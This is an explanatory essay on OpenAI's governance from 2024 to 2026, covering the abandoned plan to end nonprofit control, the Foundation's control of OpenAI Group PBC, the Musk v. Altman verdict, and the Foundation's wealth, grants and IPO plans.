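In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would receive shares in exchange and spend the proceeds on charitable work in fields such as health, education and science. OpenAI said this would make the nonprofit one of the best-funded charities in history.

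*Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* (2026) lists some who objected or began scrutinizing OpenAI: state attorneys general, experts in nonprofit law, competitors, Nobel laureates, much of California's philanthropic community, and Musk. Their interests differed, but they broadly argued that a duty to investors would clash with OpenAI's mission of safety and public benefit.

Former employees were among the most prominent opponents. Some signed *Not for Private Gain*, the open letter that quoted Brockman's Hacker News comment. The letter argued that no amount of equity could make up for the loss of control, because the nonprofit existed to make sure that AGI benefits everyone and could do more for that purpose by governing a leading AI company than by giving away money. A charity that funds hospitals, for example, cannot stop the release of a dangerous model. Twelve former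 employees also asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to six nonprofit organisations that had opposed the plan. The organisations called this an attempt to silence them, while OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind their campaigns.

The two attorneys general had more leverage than any of these critics. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if one misuses its assets. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so both states' attorneys general had authority over it. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

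This episode supports the critics' fear of further changes better than anything else in OpenAI's history. The board that was supposed to protect the nonprofit's control proposed giving it up, and opponents and public officials then persuaded or pressed the board to change its mind. OpenAI deserves some credit for listening, but the safeguard that worked came from charity law, not from anything OpenAI designed in 2019.

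### The structure since October 2025

According to OpenAI, the restructuring of 28 October 2025 gave the Foundation 26% of the shares in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

The Foundation controls the Group through special voting rights rather than its 26% stake. These rights let it appoint every member of the Group's board and replace them at any time. The Foundation keeps these rights even if OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's percentage falls.

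The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI and can halt the release of a model. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general that the Group's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. This rule is stronger than the one public benefit corporations normally have.

The main weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. Ten of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also serve on the Group's board. The other, Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, attends the Group's meetings as a nonvoting observer. If the Foundation wanted to replace the Group's directors for neglecting the mission, those ten would be judging their own work.

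OpenAI said the two boards share members "to avoid fragmented governance". Boards with different members might well have quarrelled, and a company in a fast-moving industry has good reasons to avoid that, but an overseer that never disagrees with the company is not much use. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. That deadline passed in October 2026, and *Our structure* still lists Kolter as the only such director.

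The board's membership has also changed. Of the current directors, only Altman and D'Angelo were on the board when OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in 2019. Paul Christiano, a newer member, used to lead OpenAI's research on making AI systems do what people intend, so the board includes someone with deep knowledge of the dangers that OpenAI said the structure was meant to address.

The nonprofit's board lost its power to end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its access until 2032, including to AGI models, and that an independent panel would verify any claim to have built AGI. The two companies dropped the AGI clause altogether in April 2026.

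### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, first in a California state court and then in federal court. According to Deseret News (2026), he alleged that OpenAI had breached its founding contract by putting commercial interests ahead of the public good. Musk had given OpenAI about $44 million and said OpenAI had broken the terms of the donation. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed, and later asked the court to award any damages to OpenAI's charity. Reports of the amount he sought range from $134 billion to $150 billion.

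The case made public a lot of evidence about what the founders had wanted, some of it awkward for each side. In private notes from 2017, Brockman wondered what would take him to $1 billion and wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk by turning it into a company without him. OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes out of context. Brockman later received a stake in the company, but Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in it.

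Musk, too, was willing to give up a pure nonprofit in those years. In September 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit company, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman. He warned that the proposed terms could give Musk absolute control over AGI, and he asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk answered that the others should either start something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. But early in 2018 he proposed taking control, through a majority stake in a for-profit company or by merging OpenAI into Tesla. The other founders refused.

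This evidence makes it hard to believe that any of the founders thought only about the mission. It gives some support to the critics who had asked what would happen when money and the mission conflicted. It does not prove that the 2019 structure was a sham, because people who hope to get rich can still write rules that limit their own profits.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that the jury took two hours and that the verdict form covered only the time limits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and said a substantial amount of evidence supported it.

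Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so a three-year limit goes back to August 2021. By then OpenAI had announced the capped-profit company, taken Microsoft's first $1 billion and begun selling access to its models, all in public. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk never told him Microsoft's investments violated any commitment. The verdict is therefore better evidence that OpenAI changed openly than that it had the right to change.

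OpenAI's lawyers had also argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The jury did not decide either argument. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Even if he wins there, the judges may only decide whether he sued in time.

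### The Foundation's money and the planned share offering

OpenAI can point to its nonprofit's wealth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. The Foundation began that year with about $14 million on hand and ended it with shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth about $26.8 billion. Together, these exceed the assets of either Harvard University or the Gates Foundation.

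The additional rights come from a warrant, a contract that will give the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. New investment has reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22.5%. The stake would be worth about $280 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking.

If you think the nonprofit's job is to spread the benefits of AI, this is a huge improvement on the $130.5 million it had raised from donors. But the Foundation has given away very little of its wealth so far. It granted about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. It is not a private foundation, so it is not bound by the US requirement that private foundations distribute about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion in its case.

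The Foundation received its shares only two months before the end of 2025 and can't easily sell them, so it would be unfair to judge it on that year alone. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026) reported a much larger commitment in March. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that the year's planned spending would cover disease research, jobs, resilience to AI and community programmes. Among the grants for which Inside Philanthropy listed amounts, most of the money was for a community fund: $40.5 million announced in December 2025, $9.5 million in June 2026 and $50 million planned for later in the year.

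Other charities have also questioned the Foundation's independence. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported concerns about how closely it remained tied to the company and who would hold it accountable. Nearly everything the Foundation owns is OpenAI stock, so if its safety committee blocked an important product, its endowment would probably shrink. OpenAI presents the shared interest in growth as an advantage. It is one for grant-making, but it also creates a conflict of interest when the Foundation supervises the company. The 2019 rules had tried to limit such conflicts among individual directors.

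A public share offering would add many more investors. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for one in June 2026, but said it might wait because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September Altman ruled out an offering that year, citing the work still needed on safety and alignment, and on cooperation between the industry and governments (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

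Altman's decision is slight evidence that safety can still delay something investors want, although OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that weak demand had led OpenAI to cut its latest private fundraising target to up to $20 billion, from the $30 billion it had sought in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion.

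If the offering goes ahead on the present terms, the Foundation will still choose the board, and new shareholders will buy their stock knowing they can't outvote it on who runs OpenAI. They can sell their shares if they dislike the Foundation's decisions, though, and if that lowers the share price, the Foundation's endowment will fall too.
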